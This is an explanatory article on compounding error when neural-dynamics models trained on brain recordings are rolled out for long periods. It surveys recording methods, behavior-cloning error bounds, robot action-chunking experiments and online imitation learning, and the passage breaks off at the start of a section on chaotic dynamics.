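# Compounding error in long rollouts of models trained on brain recordings

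## How a model of recorded brain activity is trained and run

A learned neural dynamics model is a computer program, usually an artificial neural network, that researchers fit to recordings of brain activity until it predicts the next moment of activity from the moments before it. Many of these models also take in what the person or animal was seeing and hearing at the time. After training, the model can run without further brain recordings by using its prediction for one moment as part of its input for the next. Researchers call this a rollout, and it can continue indefinitely.

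Every prediction is slightly wrong, so a rollout has slightly wrong input from its second step onward, and the errors can build on one another, which is called compounding error. Machine learning researchers know it best from behavior cloning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. Compounding error affects whether a brain model fitted to minutes or hours of recording could run coherently for hours or years, with stable goals and priorities.

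### What the recordings contain

No instrument records every neuron in a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, a survey of the field, found no organism in which anyone had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons at once.

In calcium imaging, experimenters breed animals whose neurons make a protein that glows when calcium flows into the cell, which happens when the neuron fires, and a microscope films the glow. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one larval zebrafish this way for about two hours. The fish's head was fixed while patterns moved beneath it, and the microscope took 914 milliseconds to scan the brain once, so the recording has 7,879 frames. Calcium is only a proxy for spikes, the millisecond pulses neurons use to signal, and one frame can blur many spikes together.

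Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can be used on people without surgery, but it measures the oxygen level of the blood, which lags neural activity by seconds. *BrainVista* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI from four people, with the cortex divided into 1,000 patches and one reading per patch every 1.49 seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the skull. It resolves milliseconds (Gohil, Cho and Parker Jones, *MEG-Mamba*, 2026) but not individual neurons. *Scaling Next-Brain-Token Prediction for MEG* (Csaky, 2026) uses data from 68 brain regions at 100 samples a second. The 420 hours of training data come from 4,403 sessions, which average under six minutes each.

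Electrodes in brain tissue record individual spikes from very few cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a dense probe inserted during human surgery records up to about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. A permanently implanted array can work for years but usually distinguishes fewer than 150 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. These methods all largely miss chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how whole circuits behave. In every species the survey covers, a lifetime is at least 100 to 1,000 times as long as the longest recordings.

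### One-step training

Write $x_t$ for the recorded activity at step $t$ (one number per neuron, patch or region) and $s_t$ for the sights and sounds that accompany it. A one-step predictor is a function $f$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that turns the past into an estimate of the next step:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_t;\; s_1,\dots,s_{t+1})$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to make a loss small. Yin and colleagues use the squared distance between estimate and recording, summed over all steps and computed on a compressed version of the activity:

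$$L(\theta)=\sum_t \lVert x_{t+1}-\hat{x}_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Other models differ in the score and agree on the principle. Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior*, predict each neuron's probability of spiking and use cross-entropy, a loss that punishes confident wrong probabilities heavily. Csaky first translates the MEG signal into tokens, symbols from a fixed vocabulary like those of a language model, and minimizes

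$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid y_1,\dots,y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Huang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *MEG-GPT*, point out that predicting the next step of a time series amounts to fitting a generative model of it, which is why a predictor can double as a simulator.

In all these losses, the model predicts each step from the recorded past, which is called teacher forcing. However badly it predicts step 50, its input for step 51 contains the recorded step 50. This keeps training stable, but training never scores the model on a continuation of its own output.

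A model also minimizes squared-error loss by predicting the average of the possible next states. If a region's signal is equally likely to jump up or down, the average is no jump, which may never happen in the brain. A one-step test hardly penalizes this, but in a rollout the model takes that average as its next input. Csaky's model instead draws one token at random from the predicted probabilities, so two runs from the same start will differ.

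### Rollout

A rollout begins from a stretch of real recording that ends at step $T$. For a model whose input window is $\tau$ steps long, and leaving out the stimulus, the first predictions are:

$$\hat{x}_{T+1}=f_\theta(x_{T-\tau+1},\dots,x_T)$$

$$\hat{x}_{T+2}=f_\theta(x_{T-\tau+2},\dots,x_T,\hat{x}_{T+1})$$

$$\hat{x}_{T+3}=f_\theta(x_{T-\tau+3},\dots,x_T,\hat{x}_{T+1},\hat{x}_{T+2})$$

The top line is an ordinary one-step prediction from true input. The first wrong input enters in the line below it, as $\hat{x}_{T+1}$. With a window of a single step, the error of that prediction splits into two parts:

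$$\hat{x}_{T+2}-x_{T+2}=\big[f_\theta(\hat{x}_{T+1})-f_\theta(x_{T+1})\big]+\big[f_\theta(x_{T+1})-x_{T+2}\big]$$

The right-hand bracket is the one-step error, which training makes small. The one-step loss does not measure the left-hand bracket, which is the earlier error after it has passed through the model. Depending on $f$, the model may shrink or enlarge that earlier error.

The length of the window determines how soon a model has only its own predictions of brain activity to work from. The zebrafish model of Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues has a window of 12 steps, about 4 seconds, so from the thirteenth prediction its input contains no recorded activity. Csaky's window is about a minute and the test runs last nearly four, so the same is true for most of each run. Yin and colleagues use 40 steps of history and roll out for 20, about 30 seconds, so more than half of the brain history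 behind even the last prediction is recorded. Two published rollouts of the same length can therefore be very different tests if the models' windows differ.

Yin and colleagues also run a stimulus-driven rollout, in which the model keeps receiving the actual film that the volunteers watched. They block the connections through which errors in the estimated brain activity could affect the network's representation of the film, so one of the two inputs stays correct throughout. An embodied rollout has no input protected in this way, because the model's output moves a real or simulated body and what that body then senses, including the effects of the model's mistakes, is the next input. In *BrainWorld* (2026), an fMRI model that generates 40 frames at a time, errors carry over through both the generated activity and a table, computed from that activity, of which regions rise and fall together,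 since both are inputs to the next block.

Some models make long forecasts without a rollout. The baseline models of Lueckmann and colleagues predict only the next 32 frames, about half a minute, and they predict each frame directly from recorded context, without feeding any predictions back in.

The literature has two opposite names for this procedure. Csaky calls it open-loop, because no new brain measurements correct the run. Other researchers call it closed-loop, because the model's output feeds back into its input. Zanichelli and colleagues also use "closed-loop", but for simulations that connect a model nervous system to a body and an environment.

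One frame from the zebrafish is a point in a space of 71,721 dimensions, but neurons act in groups and overall activity stays within limits, so real frames occupy only a small part of that space, called the data manifold. The one-step loss constrains $f$ only on inputs from this manifold. If a rollout leaves it, the output of $f$ depends on the architecture and the details of training, and nothing guarantees that the rollout will return. This mismatch between training inputs and the inputs met in use is called distribution shift. Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues compared real and predicted brain states on low-dimensional maps and found that the two largely overlap. However, they predicted only one step ahead from real input, so the overlap is little evidence of where a long rollout ends up.

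### Why anyone would run such a model for long

Some uses need only seconds of simulated activity. For example, Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues want to test stimulation patterns on the model before trying them on fish. The uses that need hours or years mostly involve modeling minds. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) assess a proposal for embodied digital twins, which are models trained to continue recordings of brain activity and behavior and then placed in virtual bodies. The hope is to reproduce the human mind, including its capacity for cooperation and its good sense in unfamiliar situations. They warn that a faithful copy would have human flaws too. They also note that genetically identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy that receives different inputs may turn out differently from its original.

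In *WBE and DRL* (whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning), Gwern had earlier made a more modest case for imitating brain data, crediting the idea to starspawn0, a Reddit commenter. Gwern argued that discussions of artificial brains usually assume either that someone scans one particular brain almost neuron by neuron or that a machine learns everything from scratch. An option between these is to treat fMRI, scalp recordings and eye movements as demonstrations for a network to imitate. Each brain is then one sample from a population, and the aim is for the network to learn the algorithm that brains share. Gwern conceded that such methods did not necessarily beat the alternatives on any task, but thought it quite plausible that they would lead to general intelligence long before anyone emulated a whole brain.

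*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) defines an emulator as a model that predicts the next neural state from earlier states and stimuli, and decodes behavior from the neural state. Mitelut argues that, with enough data at fine enough resolution, a model trained only on neural activity and behavior could become functionally indistinguishable from its source, possibly including conscious experience, without any account of the mechanism. The central conjecture is that behavior and experience depend on the sequence of neural states and not on what caused the sequence. As support, Mitelut cites operations on awake patients in which electrical stimulation produced emotions, images and an urge to act, and experiments in which activating neurons with light gave mice perceptions that led to behavior.

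Those experiments show that outside stimulation can start a state in a living brain, which then continues it through its own activity. In a rollout, the model has to produce the later states itself, and the experiments don't show whether it can. Mitelut does not expect current fMRI alone to be enough for a perfect emulator, though the theory does not rule it out in principle, and estimates that recording 15 rodents at 128 sites for two years would give on the order of 100 trillion data points, roughly the estimated size of GPT-4's training set. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that more data would be enough, noting that passive recordings often do not determine a model's parameters uniquely. They reserve the word "emulation" for models that implement the brain's own causal dynamics. They compare a mere simulation to a language model trained on someone's diary, which reproduces the person's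 style and opinions but probably makes up a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. A brain recording carries far more information than a diary, so the comparison does not refute Mitelut, but it does show where they disagree.

### How many steps a year takes

The table converts running time into steps for the three kinds of model. The last column is based on the deliberately crude assumption that each step has the same independent chance $p$ of permanently ruining the run. The chance of surviving $N$ steps is then about $e^{-pN}$, so a 50% chance of surviving requires $p\approx 0.69/N$.

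| Model | Steps | Per hour | Per year | Chance of ruin per step that gives even odds of lasting a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish calcium imaging (Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues) | 3 a second | 10,800 | about 95 million | 1 in 140 million |
| Human fMRI (Yin and colleagues) | one per 1.49 seconds | about 2,400 | about 21 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Human MEG (Csaky) | 400 tokens a second | 1.44 million | about 12.6 billion | 1 in 18 billion |

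The last column is a rough guide to scale rather than a forecast, because real errors are not independent and can sometimes be corrected. The length of a step is also partly a design choice. Csaky's model uses 16 tokens for each 40-millisecond slice of MEG, and a year contains about 790 million slices. A model that generated fMRI in blocks of 40 frames, as *BrainWorld* does, would need only about 530,000 steps a year at 1.49 seconds a frame, but each step would have to predict a whole minute correctly. The ratio of running time to recorded time does not depend on step length. A year is about 4,400 times as long as the two-hour zebrafish recording.

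### What "working for a year" could mean

At a minimum, the model's outputs should neither grow without limit nor settle at a constant value during a run. Some designs rule out unlimited growth. The last operation in the zebrafish model squeezes every output between 0 and 1, and Csaky's model can emit only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the outputs of both stay bounded however bad the predictions become. Both models could still stop producing activity or repeat the same outputs.

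Realistic activity has to meet a stricter standard, in which the rhythms, the correlations between regions and the share of time spent in each state should match those of a real brain. Csaky tests for this by cutting each run into 30-second windows, computing features such as the strength of the alpha rhythm, and counting how often a generated run falls outside the range that holds the middle 90 percent of real recordings at that point. A year-long run has no comparable recordings to be tested against, since a five-minute session doesn't include a night's sleep or a bereavement.

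A run can be realistic without preserving what sets the recorded person apart, including their memories and habits. In Csaky's control, generated activity should be closer to the true continuation of its own session than activity generated from a different session with the same task is. The person, the day and the state of the scanner all change together between sessions, so this control cannot isolate the person's contribution. Gohil and colleagues condition their model on a label for the recording session, so information about the individual comes partly from that label and the run does not have to preserve it on its own. Gwern's proposal aims at what brains have in common, so it does not need this kind of stability.

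The model should also preserve the recorded person's values, meaning that its goals and priorities should change no more over time than the person's would have. A run might preserve someone's alpha rhythm but lose their honesty, or lose their memories but keep their priorities, and measures of activity would not reveal either case. Testing for this requires comparing choices that the model and the person make over a long period. An hour of recording captures a person's values at practically a single moment, with almost no information about how they change or what restores them after a shock. A model with a four-second window can hold values only in its parameters and in the last four seconds of its own activity. The parameters stay fixed during a rollout, so they cannot drift, although the situations in which they operate can.

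## Proofs about accumulating error when a learner copies an expert

Predicting the next moment of brain activity is formally behavior cloning. The brain is the expert, its recent activity is the situation in which the expert acts, and the next frame of activity is the action. In their slides *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie treat large language model training the same way, with the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. Theorems about behavior cloning therefore apply to brain models if the theorems' assumptions hold. The table sets out the parallel and where it is loose.

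| Behavior cloning | Brain model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The recorded brain | Its next state also depends on neurons and chemicals that nobody recorded |
| State | The activity in the model's input window, plus sights and sounds | This is a small part of the brain's real state |
| Action | The next frame or token of activity | A noisy brain has no single right next frame |
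| Response of the environment | The new frame joins the input and the oldest one drops out | With a body, the world also responds, in ways the model may not know |
| Demonstration | One recording session | Sessions last minutes or hours, far less than the runs of interest |
| Cost of a mistake | No agreed measure | Realism, individuality and values would each give a different cost |

### The quadratic bound and the linear bound

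Ross and Bagnell proved the classical result in 2010. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run, and suppose that in the states the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. Each step costs at most 1. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ if it gets $t-1$ steps right and then errs, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. Up to that point it has only been in states that the expert would also have visited, so $\varepsilon$ is the correct error rate. After the mistake it may be somewhere that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it pays the full cost on that step and every later one, $T-t+1$ steps in all. The expected cost is then

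$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\;\lesssim\;\min\{T,\;T^2\varepsilon\}$$

The square of $T$ appears because a longer run has more chances for a first mistake and more steps left for that mistake to spoil. If the learner gets back on course immediately after each mistake, only the mistakes themselves add to the expected cost, which is then $T\varepsilon$.

For $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $T=10{,}800$, which is an hour of the zebrafish model at three steps a second, a learner whose mistakes are corrected at once makes about one mistake and loses about one step. Without correction, the sum above comes to about 4,200 steps off course, or 39 percent of the hour, at the same accuracy per step. The expression $T^2\varepsilon$ gives 11,664, which is longer than the run, so the quadratic bound is uninformative at this length. The quadratic growth is visible in shorter runs. The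 uncorrected learner spends about 150 steps off course in ten minutes and about 27 times as many in an hour, which is six times as long. Its first mistake comes after 56 minutes on average, so in a run of a year it would be off course practically the whole time.

Real tasks fall between these extremes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure where a task falls with a recoverability parameter:

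$$\mu=\max_{x,a,h}\big(Q_h(x,\pi^\star_h(x))-Q_h(x,a)\big)_+$$

Here $\pi^\star_h(x)$ is the expert's action in state $x$ at step $h$, and $Q_h(x,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ there and following the expert from then on. So $\mu$ is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. This is about one step's reward when $\mu$ is about 1, and nearly the whole run's reward when $\mu$ is close to $T$. A learner that errs at rate $\varepsilon$ in the states it visits itself loses at most about $\mu T\varepsilon$ in total.

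Brains recover well from small disturbances such as a startle or a sneeze, but that is not enough for the linear bound to cover models of them. $\mu$ describes what happens when the expert takes over after the slip, and in a rollout the brain never takes over. The model must itself have learned how the brain recovers, including in states that the recording may not contain.

### Asking the expert what to do

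In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a method for teaching a learner to recover. The programmer first trains the learner on ordinary demonstrations and then lets it act. The expert looks at the states that the learner reached, including those it reached by mistake, and labels each one with the action the expert would have taken there. The programmer adds these labels to the training data, retrains, and repeats the cycle. For a deterministic expert, one that always does the same thing in the same state, Foster and colleagues give the resulting loss as at most of order

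$$\mu T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of practice runs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies from which the learner chooses. (A policy is a rule for picking actions.) If $\mu$ is a small constant, the loss grows linearly with the length of the run.

Without recoverability, such queries may not help. Rajaraman and colleagues studied problems with a finite set $S$ of states and $N$ runs of data. They proved that for any learner, even one that can consult the expert while it acts, there is a problem on which its loss is at least of order $|S|T^2/N$. Plain behavior cloning of a deterministic expert never does worse than that order. Some states will not appear in the $N$ runs, and when the learner reaches one later, it has no data on what the expert would do there or where its own actions lead. The proof uses a problem in which a wrong guess in such a state causes a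 large loss. This is consistent with the guarantee for DAgger, because $\mu$ can be as large as $T$.

Rajaraman and colleagues also corrected a common reading of the 2010 result. In Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, a learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ loses about $T^2\varepsilon$, but behavior cloning would learn to copy that expert perfectly from a single demonstration. The example shows that a given error rate can cause a large loss, but not that a low error rate is hard to reach.

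They found that a learner can do better if it knows exactly how the environment responds to every action. Their algorithm for this case copies a deterministic expert wherever the demonstrations show what to do, and elsewhere picks actions that keep the overall pattern of states it visits close to the expert's. Its loss grows at most as $|S|T^{3/2}/N$. The environment is also known exactly for a brain model without a body, because it only adds the model's latest prediction to the input window. But the bound gives no usable number for a brain, because $|S|$ is the number of distinct states, and two frames of 71,721 neurons are practically never identical.

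Querying the expert does help in some problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first move follows a very complicated rule, but a bad first move is easy to repair on the second step. A learner that can query the expert can ignore the first move and learn the repair from a handful of runs, whereas a learner with only recordings of the expert has to copy the first move and needs more data as the rule gets more complex.

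DAgger has no direct counterpart for brains. To label a state that a model generated, an experimenter would have to put the living brain into that state, including its unrecorded neurons, and then watch what it did next. Stimulation can shift brain activity in some direction, but it cannot set every neuron to a chosen value. One partial substitute is to describe to a person a situation the model reached and ask what they would do. This labels choices but not neural activity, and it relies on people predicting their own behavior accurately.

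The other is re-anchoring, which moves the model to the brain's state instead of the brain to the model's. In the worked example, the uncorrected learner is off course 39 percent of the time when re-anchored once an hour, and about 0.9 percent when re-anchored once a minute. Re-anchoring requires measuring the original brain for as long as the model runs. The model also learns nothing about the states it strayed into unless it is retrained.

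### When the length of the run drops out

The classical bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues asked instead how much a learner loses after training on $n$ complete demonstrations, if it minimizes the logarithmic loss. Language models and Csaky's MEG model train on this loss, which is small when the learner gives high probability to what the expert actually did. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's loss of reward is at most

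$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward available in a run. The length $T$ does not appear.

The proof counts runs that contain a disagreement, regardless of how many steps each disagreement affects. Let $q$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. Until the first disagreement the two are in the same states, so $q$ is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. An error measured on the expert's runs therefore carries over to the learner's own runs without growing. A deterministic candidate policy that would disagree with the expert somewhere in a run with probability $q$ has a $(1-q)^n$ chance of matching the expert throughout $n$ demonstrations. The candidates that remain after $n$ demonstrations have $q$ of about $\log|\Pi|/n$ or less, however long the demonstrations are, and a run with a disagreement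 loses at most $R$ in total reward.

This result requires that the total reward $R$ not grow with the length of the run. If the learner can lose reward at every step, then $R=T$ and the loss is linear in $T$, and no learner can improve on that in general, even with access to the expert and with $\mu=1$. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, so that $\log|\Pi|$ stays constant. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns, though DAgger can still reduce it. The set of candidates must contain the expert, an assumption called realizability. Finally, $n$ counts complete demonstrations of length $T$, so a learner that will run twice as long needs demonstrations twice as long.

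The last condition is the biggest problem for brain models. Csaky's 4,403 sessions average under six minutes, so the theorem could at best cover rollouts of about six minutes. A guarantee for a year would need many recordings that each last a year. Even for six minutes, the bound is too loose to be useful. A hypothetical network with a million parameters of 16 bits each has $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 million, and dividing that by the 4,403 sessions gives a bound thousands of times larger than the greatest possible loss. Networks usually need much less data than such counts imply, so the loose bound is not evidence that the model fails.

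Realizability is the other weak point. Foster and colleagues ensured it in their experiments by using neural networks as experts and giving the learner the same architecture. On a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the learner's loss did not grow significantly as they lengthened the runs. The loss did grow with length on a language task in which the learner had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network to handle longer strings, and the weights of their expert networks did grow with string length. A year in a person's life is probably more like the bracket task than like walking, since it draws on memories and habits that a six-minute session does not use.

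No model fitted to 68 brain regions can match the brain exactly, so even the best candidate differs from the expert. If that candidate disagrees with a deterministic expert at a rate $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ per step, behavior cloning that simply counts disagreements can lose of order $RT\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, no matter how much data it has. Foster and colleagues prove a guarantee without the factor of $T$ for behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, provided the mismatch is small in a stricter measure, the chi-squared divergence between the probabilities of whole runs. But even a tiny mismatch at each step accumulates in that measure as the run gets longer, and it would grow exponentially if the steps were independent.

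Brains are also noisy experts. The same film produces somewhat different activity each time, so even a perfect copy of a brain would depart from any particular recording almost at once, and the probability $q$ is no longer a useful measure. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the quadratic bound still holds if $\varepsilon$ is redefined as the distance between the learner's and the expert's probabilities for the next action. Foster and colleagues compare the probabilities of entire runs. For noisy experts their bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. If $R$ is fixed, the bound still doesn't depend on the length of the run. If every step can incur a loss, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $T^2$, even in a problem with three states, two actions and two candidate policies, and querying the expert doesn't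 help.

That number falls back to linear in $T$ if no single action can change the expected outcome much, for better or worse. For a brain, this condition requires that momentary fluctuations have little lasting effect. Most probably meet it, but a fluctuation that tips a person into a major decision may not. These results apply only to learners that reproduce the spread of the expert's behavior, so they don't cover models trained on squared error, such as the fMRI model of Yin and colleagues, which predict an average.

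### Activity that varies continuously

The proofs so far count mistakes, which makes more sense for chess moves or tokens than for joint angles or blood-oxygen signals, where the learner is almost never exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. From $n$ samples of a reasonably smooth function on an interval, a learner can estimate the function to within an error of about $1/n$, yet the probability that it matches the function exactly at a new point may be zero. A bound proportional to the number of inexact actions is then useless.

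They show that the problem is more than a matter of counting. They consider systems that follow $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the action, and they require the system to forget disturbances quickly. For two runs with different starting points and different actions,

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\gamma^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\gamma^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert,\qquad \gamma<1$$

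so the effect of any difference dies away exponentially. They require the same of the system when the expert is in control. This looks like the safest possible setting for a copier. They nevertheless construct a family of such systems in which the learner can make its training error as small as some $\eta$, but its error in operation is at least of order

$$\min\{1.05^{T}\eta,\;c\}$$

where $c$ depends on how steep and how curved the learner's policy may be. The bound holds for every learning method that uses only the demonstrations and produces a smooth policy, either deterministic or with the same random noise in every state. At 5 percent a step, the error doubles every 14 steps. If the cap $c$ allows it, a training error of one in a million becomes an error of order one in about 280 steps, which is a minute and a half at the zebrafish model's rate. The 5 percent comes from the constructed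 family and is no estimate for brains.

In the construction there are two possible systems and two possible experts. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would make the other unstable, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which pair is real. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well makes one of the two systems unstable, and small errors then grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues ran learners on a system of this type. Behavior cloning with squared error went badly off course. Random or zero actions produced larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and by the end both had smaller errors than every learned policy.

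The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. A learner that knew this could consider only policies that keep the system stable, which would prevent the exponential growth. In a brain rollout without a body, the response is known because each prediction becomes part of the next input, so the theorem does not rule out a stable rollout. Achieving one, however, requires restricting training to stable models, which ordinary one-step training does not do. Small disturbances to the brain's own activity must also die out, which they will not do if that activity is chaotic. The exception does not extend to an embodied rollout unless the model also has an accurate account of the body and the world. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that if the system is unstable on its own, exponential error is unavoidable in the worst case for any learner that has only demonstrations.

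Converting activity into tokens, as Csaky does, makes exact matches possible again. But the conversion rounds the activity, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error can also compound exponentially.

One of their positive results may apply to brains. Plain behavior cloning avoids severe compounding if the expert corrects deviations and its runs are spread out enough around their usual course, because the data then include what the expert does when slightly off course. Noise inside a brain produces some of this spread in every recording, but noise in the measuring instrument changes only the recorded numbers, not the brain, so the recording contains no response to it. Much of the moment-to-moment variation in fMRI and MEG comes from the instrument, so it is hard to say how far the condition holds for them.

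The lower bound also does not cover policies whose randomness depends on the state, or policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) shows that action chunking, which means committing to sequences of actions, and collecting demonstrations with deliberate exploration each avoid exponential error, in different regimes. It attributes this to stability. Simchowitz and Pfrommer are among the authors, so the paper extends the 2025 result and is not an independent challenge to it.

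### Robot tests of long action sequences

Action chunking, in which a robot executes up to a second of planned movement before looking again, was already common in robotics before these proofs. Robots that use it often do better than robots that replan at every step, and the usual explanation was that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation against the alternative that long action sequences help because they keep a robot with almost no memory committed to one plan. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, but most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames.

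Zeng and colleagues trained policies that see two frames and predict 15 actions, and varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before replanning. With human demonstrations on four simulated tasks, an intermediate number worked best. When they replaced the human with a programmed expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, replanning after every action worked best on all four tasks. On a furniture assembly task, they then gave the programmed expert hidden habits, such as pauses of a predetermined length, and longer sequences worked better again. Robots that replanned frequently typically failed by lining up a table leg again and again without ever inserting it, because two frames contain no information about how many times they had already tried.

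Zeng and colleagues also reduced compounding error directly to see whether the preference for long sequences would go away. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless expert did best with four actions at a time, which fits the compounding-error account. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, extra data changed the best length only slightly. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, with 40 corrections each, also changed it slightly for the memoryless expert and not noticeably for the expert with hidden habits. Both tests used a single task. They conclude that compounding error matters, but that the expert's hidden memory usually matters much more once there are a few hundred demonstrations.

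Zeng and colleagues report that Zhang's group found long sequences useful on another task even with a fully observable expert. Zeng's group suspects this was because there was too little training data or because the expert succeeded only about 70 percent of the time. They say that Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, also credit the expert's memory, along with reduced compounding error and an averaging effect.

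Giving the policy more history largely removed the need for long action sequences. On the furniture task, with 1,000 demonstrations from the programmed expert with hidden habits, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and replanned after fewer than four actions succeeded 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent for the best two-frame policy. On a real robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, the best two-frame policy succeeded in 75 percent of trials and the best eight-frame policy in 90 percent. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference could be chance. The best results were worse with twelve frames than with eight, probably because longer inputs need more data.

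A brain, as an expert, has a great deal of hidden memory. The zebrafish model has a window of only four seconds, so it has the same problem as the robot with any behavior whose timing depends on something older. Its rollout could then get stuck repeating a plausible pattern. An observer might blame compounding error, but the cause would be the missing information, and better accuracy per step would not fix it.

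Brain models that generate activity in blocks, as *BrainWorld* does, also avoid one drawback that long blocks have for robots. A robot that commits to a long sequence of actions ignores new camera images in the meantime. A brain rollout without a body receives no new measurements, so it loses nothing in this way, although predicting a long block well is harder than predicting one frame. A longer window of past frames also helps a brain rollout less than it helps a robot, because the robot's extra frames show what really happened, while the model's soon consist of its own predictions.

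### A learner that keeps asking

All the guarantees above assume that runs restart, so the learner can gather many independent demonstrations from the same starting point, but a person's life doesn't restart. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, dropped both this assumption and the separation between training and use. Their learner acts from the first step and may call on the demonstrator whenever it is uncertain.

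The learner starts with a list of possible demonstrators $\pi$, each with a prior probability $w(\pi)$, and updates these probabilities each time it sees the real demonstrator act. At every step it keeps a set of leading candidates, which is larger when the caution parameter $\alpha$ is smaller. For each possible action it finds the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives to that action, and it takes the action with that probability. When the candidates disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the learner hands the step to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

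Write $\theta_t$ for the probability that the learner asks at step $t$, $|A|$ for the number of possible actions, and $w$ for the prior probability of the true demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

The right-hand side is finite, so the questions become rarer, although they may never stop entirely. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true demonstrator always stays among the leading candidates. In that case, the learner's own choices converge on the demonstrator's, and any event that would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control stays unlikely with the learner in control. This holds however bad the event is, whereas the classical bounds assume a limit on how bad each step or run can be.

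The paper's example is a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. The learner has about half a million candidate agents to choose from. Over 32,768 steps it asked the real agent about 487 times on average, and in 20 runs no client left. The theorem guarantees far less than this. If all candidates start out equally likely, its bound for the example is about $2\times10^{50}$, which a sum of terms no larger than 1 cannot exceed within any realistic number of steps. The guarantee about unlikely events is similarly loose, and is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below roughly $e^{-t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}$, where $t$ is the number of steps and $s$ is the same bound. The theorem shows that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but it gives no workable failure rate.

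The learner's list must contain the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many practical settings. Someone must also set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for doing so. The results about whole runs also require the world to respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. A brain model without a body easily meets this last condition.

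The demonstrator must also be able to act from any history the learner creates. A sales representative can do this by reading an email thread that the learner has partly written and composing the next reply. A brain cannot take over from a history of neural activity that never happened in it, so for a free-running brain model the theorem has the same limitation as DAgger. The theorem fits better when the model copies a person's decisions and that person stays available to make the ones the model is uncertain about. The model could then work for a long time while asking few questions, but only while the person is alive and their values stay stable enough for their answers to remain a standard.

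## Why long runs depend on chaos, attractors and slow variables

The theorems about copying an expert mostly describe worst cases. How fast a particular brain model's errors grow also depends on the system it imitates, especially on whether brain activity magnifies or shrinks small differences.

### The limit on forecasting a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, two runs that start almost identically move apart exponentially. *PhyxMamba* (2025), a paper on reconstructing chaotic systems from short observations, gives the standard formula. A tiny starting difference $\delta_0$ grows after a time $t$ to about

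$$|\delta(t)|\approx e^{\lambda t}|\delta_0|$$

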